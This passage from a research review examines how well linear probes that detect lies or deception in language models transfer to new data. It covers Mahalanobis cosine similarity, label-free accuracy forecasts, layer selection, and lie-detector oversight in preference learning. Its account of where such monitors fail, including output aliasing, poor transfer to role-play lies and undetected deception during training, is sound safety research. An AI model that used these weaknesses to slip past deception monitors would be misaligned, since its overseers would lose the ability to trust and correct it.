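Truth probes seem to behave more like the tumour classifiers. Mallen and colleagues made a similar plot for the quirky models, using AUROC instead of accuracy, with Alice's easy questions as the source and Bob's hard questions as the target. The source score predicted transfer well for CCS and for CRC, a related unsupervised method that uses the direction along which contrast pairs differ most. It was a much worse predictor for supervised probes, which could have a high source score and transfer either well or badly.

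The poor transfer came from later layers, where some supervised probes followed the model's output, a case of the aliasing that Jayabahu describes. CCS and CRC rarely followed the output, so a user could be more confident about how they would transfer, but each recovered only 54% of the performance gap, compared with 75% for the best supervised method. Difference in means transferred well despite relatively poor source scores.

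Source scores are also uninformative when they are all close to 1. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five deception probes trained on instruction pairs. Three had a source AUROC of 1.000. One of these, a logistic regression probe on averaged activations, did best on two new datasets pooled together, with an AUROC of 0.722. The probe with the lowest source score, 0.948, came second with 0.696, while a probe with a source score of 0.996 scored only 0.571.

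Performance depended more on the target dataset than on the probe. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on one of the two new datasets, but the best score on the other, which consists of role-play, was 0.706. In the easier dataset, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples have identical replies and differ only in the system prompt. In the role-play data, the difference is in the replies. A user can't tell from the source score which kind of data they will face.

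Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make source and target accuracy negatively correlated, so that a higher source score goes with worse transfer. A linear classifier can fit wrong labels by giving weight to features unrelated to the task. These weights may do little harm on the source but cause errors when those features shift. Lie-detection data may well meet both conditions, since its labels are often disputed and a probe has thousands of dimensions to fit them with. This could be one reason why extra training data in Goyal and colleagues' experiment raised scores on familiar lies but slightly lowered them on new ones.

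### Similarity between probes

A probe should work on the target data if it points in nearly the same direction as a probe trained on that data. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the inner product of the two weight vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It treats every dimension equally, although activations barely vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues estimate that their truth data has fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

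Suppose activations have only two entries, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 0.01. One probe has weights (1, 5) and another has weights (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But the second entry varies so little that it hardly affects either probe's scores, and the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.995.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) corrects this by including the covariance matrix Σ of the target activations:

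MCS(w, r) = wᵀΣr / √(wᵀΣw · rᵀΣr)

This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target, or 0.995 in the example.

#### Why it tracks AUROC

Ying and colleagues, in their later paper on this measure, derive its relation to AUROC. Assume that half the target examples are positive. Let δ be the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, and let W be the average covariance within a class. For a probe *w* trained on the source, the separation *s* in the formula AUROC = Φ(s/√2) is

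s = wᵀδ / √(wᵀWw)

The total covariance also includes the spread between the class means, so Σ = W + ¼δδᵀ. As the reference, take the direction with the greatest possible separation on the target, r = W⁻¹δ, and call that separation *z*. Writing *k* for wᵀWw, the three products in the definition of MCS are

- wᵀΣr = s√k · (1 + z²/4)
- wᵀΣw = k · (1 + s²/4)
- rᵀΣr = z² · (1 + z²/4)

Substituting them gives

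MCS = (s/z) · √[(1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)]

which approaches s/√(4 + s²) as *z* grows. In all the real datasets they tested, *z* was above 20, which is large enough for the approximation.

A reference probe that separates the classes almost perfectly gives scores that are nearly the same as the labels. MCS is then close to the correlation between the source probe's scores and the target's labels, so it is unsurprising that it tracks AUROC.

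Suppose the similarity is 0.5. Solving 0.5 = s/√(4 + s²) gives s = 1.15, and the AUROC is Φ(1.15/√2), or 0.79. Other values follow in the same way:

| MCS | s | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.15 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 2.67 | 0.97 |

AUROC rises by about 0.06 for every 0.1 increase in similarity over most of this range. Both AUROC and MCS flatten out as *s* grows, and these effects largely cancel, so AUROC plotted against MCS is nearly a straight line until AUROC gets close to 1.

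Ying and colleagues tested this on three models and 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. They used half of each target dataset to fit the reference probe and the other half to measure AUROC. A linear fit of AUROC on MCS had an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition, while R² for ordinary cosine similarity ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. For truth probes, a table of similarities also closely matched the transfer matrix cell by cell.

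#### What it needs, and when it fails

MCS explains transfer but does not forecast it, because fitting the reference probe requires labelled target data, which could be used to measure the AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the reference without labels, using an unsupervised method such as CCS. But CCS may find the wrong feature or the wrong sign. If the sign is wrong, a similarity of 0.5 becomes −0.5, and the predicted AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.21.

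The straight-line relation is also weaker in some settings. R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79 when Ying and colleagues used difference in means as the reference, and to 0.83 when they replaced the total covariance with the within-class covariance. In simulations where even the best direction separated the classes poorly, each target had its own slope, and a single line had an R² of only 0.67.

Class imbalance also changes the slope, which matters when lies are rare. If only 1% of the target examples were lies, the probe in the worked example would still have *s* = 1.15 and an AUROC of 0.79, but its similarity would be about 0.11 instead of 0.5. Looking up 0.11 in the table for balanced data would give an AUROC of about 0.56.

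### Predictors that need no target labels

Two classifiers either give the same answer to an example or they don't, and checking this takes no labels. Baek and colleagues found that, whenever the accuracies of neural networks lay on a line, so did the rates at which pairs of networks agreed, with nearly the same slope and intercept. This gives a way to forecast accuracy:

1. Train several classifiers on the source.
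2. Measure how often each pair agrees on source data and on unlabelled target data.
3. Fit a line to the agreement rates, using the Φ⁻¹ scale.
4. Apply that line to each classifier's source accuracy.

On the small images mentioned earlier, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. It would predict 89% target accuracy for a model with 95% source accuracy, close to the 88% from the line fitted with labels. If the agreement rates do not fall on a line, as with the tumour images, the user knows that the source score may be a poor guide.

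The slopes did not match for the linear models that Baek and colleagues tested, such as logistic regression. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter later proved in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (2025) that agreement can predict performance for linear classifiers too, if the data are Gaussian and training starts from random weights.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports the experiment closest to truth probing, which used linear probes on the frozen activations of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Probes that started from different random weights produced matching lines. Probes that differed in the order or subset of their training data did not, because they agreed with each other too often on the target data, which made the forecasts too optimistic. On corrupted images, the average forecast error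 was 15% of the true accuracy with different starting weights, compared with 36% to 37% for the other two methods.

This is awkward for truth probes. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so training it to completion gives the same probe whatever the starting weights. Difference in means has no random start. A user would have to stop training early to get probes that differ in the right way.

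Aliasing is a more serious problem for predicting accuracy from agreement. If ten probes have all learned to detect the model's upcoming answer, they will agree on almost every example, including those where the model lies and all ten are wrong. A user who relied on agreement would then expect high accuracy from probes that rank examples in the reverse of the correct order.

#### Ten methods on 29 datasets

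*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with nine other label-free methods, using 1,444 trained models. Several of the methods rely on a classifier's confidence. For example, average thresholded confidence finds a confidence threshold on source data and predicts accuracy as the share of target examples above it. *ODP-Bench* measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance across models, and counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

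| Target | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images with artificial corruption | 0.99 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Newly collected photos | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Online comments, different demographics | 0.82 | 0.81 | 3 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | −0.64 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Blond men, where most blond people in training were women | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0 |

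The methods do well on artificial corruption, which earlier studies mostly tested, but much less well on many natural shifts. The bottom row is the most relevant to truth probes. The classifiers had learned to associate blond hair with women, so they were confidently wrong about blond men. Yu and colleagues also tried five methods on another dataset with no such shortcut, making predictions separately for each category of object, and the methods mostly worked. Label-free prediction therefore seems weakest when a classifier relies on a shortcut that fails on the target data, which is how many truth probes go wrong.

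Twenty-seven of the 29 datasets contain images, and none of these studies tested truth probes. The methods predict accuracy, so even a good forecast would not show whether a poor result came from bad ranking or from a score offset.

### Choosing a layer or a probe

Anyone building a probe has to choose a layer and a fitting method, even if they can't predict the probe's final score. They can compare the options on held-out source data, on a dataset left out of training, or on the target data itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued in 2020 that a method for handling unfamiliar domains is incomplete without a rule for making such choices. Yu and colleagues cite their work for the finding that no special training method had significantly outperformed ordinary training. A new probe's reported advantage may come from a more favorable selection rule than the one used for its rivals.

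Selecting a probe by its performance on the target data, as Natarajan and colleagues' oracle did, shows how well the best available probe could do, but not how well a user's probe would do. Source data is a reasonable basis for selection when source and target accuracies are linearly related. When they may not be, source data can still exclude bad candidates, which is how Mallen and colleagues' Earliest Informative Layer rule uses it. However, they proposed the rule partly because they had seen middle layers transfer best in their own experiments, so its success on the quirky models is not an independent test, even though applying the rule needs no target labels.

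Holding out a dataset tests transfer directly, but only for the kind of shift that the held-out data represents. Ying and colleagues' probes, chosen for their transfer among five types of truth, still failed on sycophantic lies. In the experiment by Hopkins and colleagues, transfer between lies depended on surface similarity, so a held-out dataset should probably look as different from the source data as the real target will.

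### When a lie detector guides training

How much a bad choice matters depends on what the detector is used for. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2026) studied detectors that help to train a model. In preference learning, a labeller picks the better of two responses and the model learns to produce responses like the preferred one, so a labeller who believes a lie will reward lying. In the paper's setup, a linear probe checks the responses first. Those it flags go to an expensive, trusted labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one that makes mistakes.

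With matching data and a threshold where the probe caught 99% of deceptive responses, 34% of responses from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters were deceptive and undetected after training, compared with 14% from one with 405 billion.

They then trained probes on other datasets, as a developer without labels for the new task would have to. The transferred probes let through about as much deception as the original, but they flagged far more honest responses. These are the false-positive rates at a threshold that catches 90% of lies:

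| Probe's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the responses | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 67% |
| True and false facts | 14% | 43% |

Out of 10,000 honest Llama responses, the matching probe would send about 30 to the trusted labeller for review, and the probe trained on facts would send 1,400. MASK was the better substitute for Llama and the worse one for Qwen, so a developer could not have picked the better substitute for one model by testing the other.

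AUROC would make the deterioration look milder. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the three Llama rates would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.998, 0.985 and 0.95, so a fall of about 0.05 in AUROC would accompany a nearly 50-fold increase in false alarms. The comparison also favors the transferred probes, because their thresholds are set to catch the same share of lies on the responses used to train the model. A developer without labels for those responses could not set the threshold this way and might also miss many lies.

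Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a version that rejects flagged responses outright instead of sending them for review. It worked almost as well as the full method when false positives were rare. But with a probe that flagged 67% of honest responses, it would penalise most honest answers during training.

Training on text from other models caused similar problems. When they trained a probe this way, it flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful responses at high detection rates. They recommend training a detector on data similar to the data it will be used on. Developers can match the source of the text more easily than they can match kinds of lies that have not yet appeared. The lies in their tests were also visible from the conversation, so a monitor that read the text would have outperformed the probes.

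### The missing study

No published study seems to have ranked the same truth probes under several test protocols and then checked the rankings against data created later. Without such a study, it remains unclear which test a builder should trust.

Existing results suggest that the rankings would often disagree. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The rank correlation between the probes' scores on the original role-play prompts and their scores when both answers followed the character's prompt is about 0.55. The correlation between scores on the original prompts and scores on the formatting test is about −0.1. With only eight probes, these figures are very uncertain, and the 0.55 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.25 to 0.9.

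Even a change of prompt template can alter how methods rank. On Mallen and colleagues' quirky Mistral models, logistic regression and difference in means on contrast pairs each recovered 87% of the gap with a single template. With a mixture of templates, logistic regression led 83% to 71%. When a standard question followed the varied text, difference in means led 78% to 65%.

A proper study could work as follows:

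1. Define at least 100 recipes for building a probe, varying the training data, fitting method, layer and choice of tokens.
2. Rank the recipes by source score, by average and worst transfer, by performance on left-out datasets and lie types, and by robustness to rewording.
3. Publish the rankings and the code before anyone collects the final test data.
4. Have independent teams produce several new datasets, with checks on what the models believe.
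5. Compare each ranking with the results on each new dataset.

With 100 recipes, the range around a correlation of 0.55 would narrow to roughly 0.4 to 0.7, or somewhat wider if many recipes were near-copies. The study should also report how much worse each protocol's top choice performs on the new data than the best recipe does. A protocol could have a high rank correlation because it orders the poor recipes correctly, but still put the wrong recipe first.

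Ranking recipes instead of finished probes would also allow the new data to come from newer models. A probe's weights work only for the model whose activations it was trained on, so a builder who switches models can reuse the recipe but has to train a new probe.
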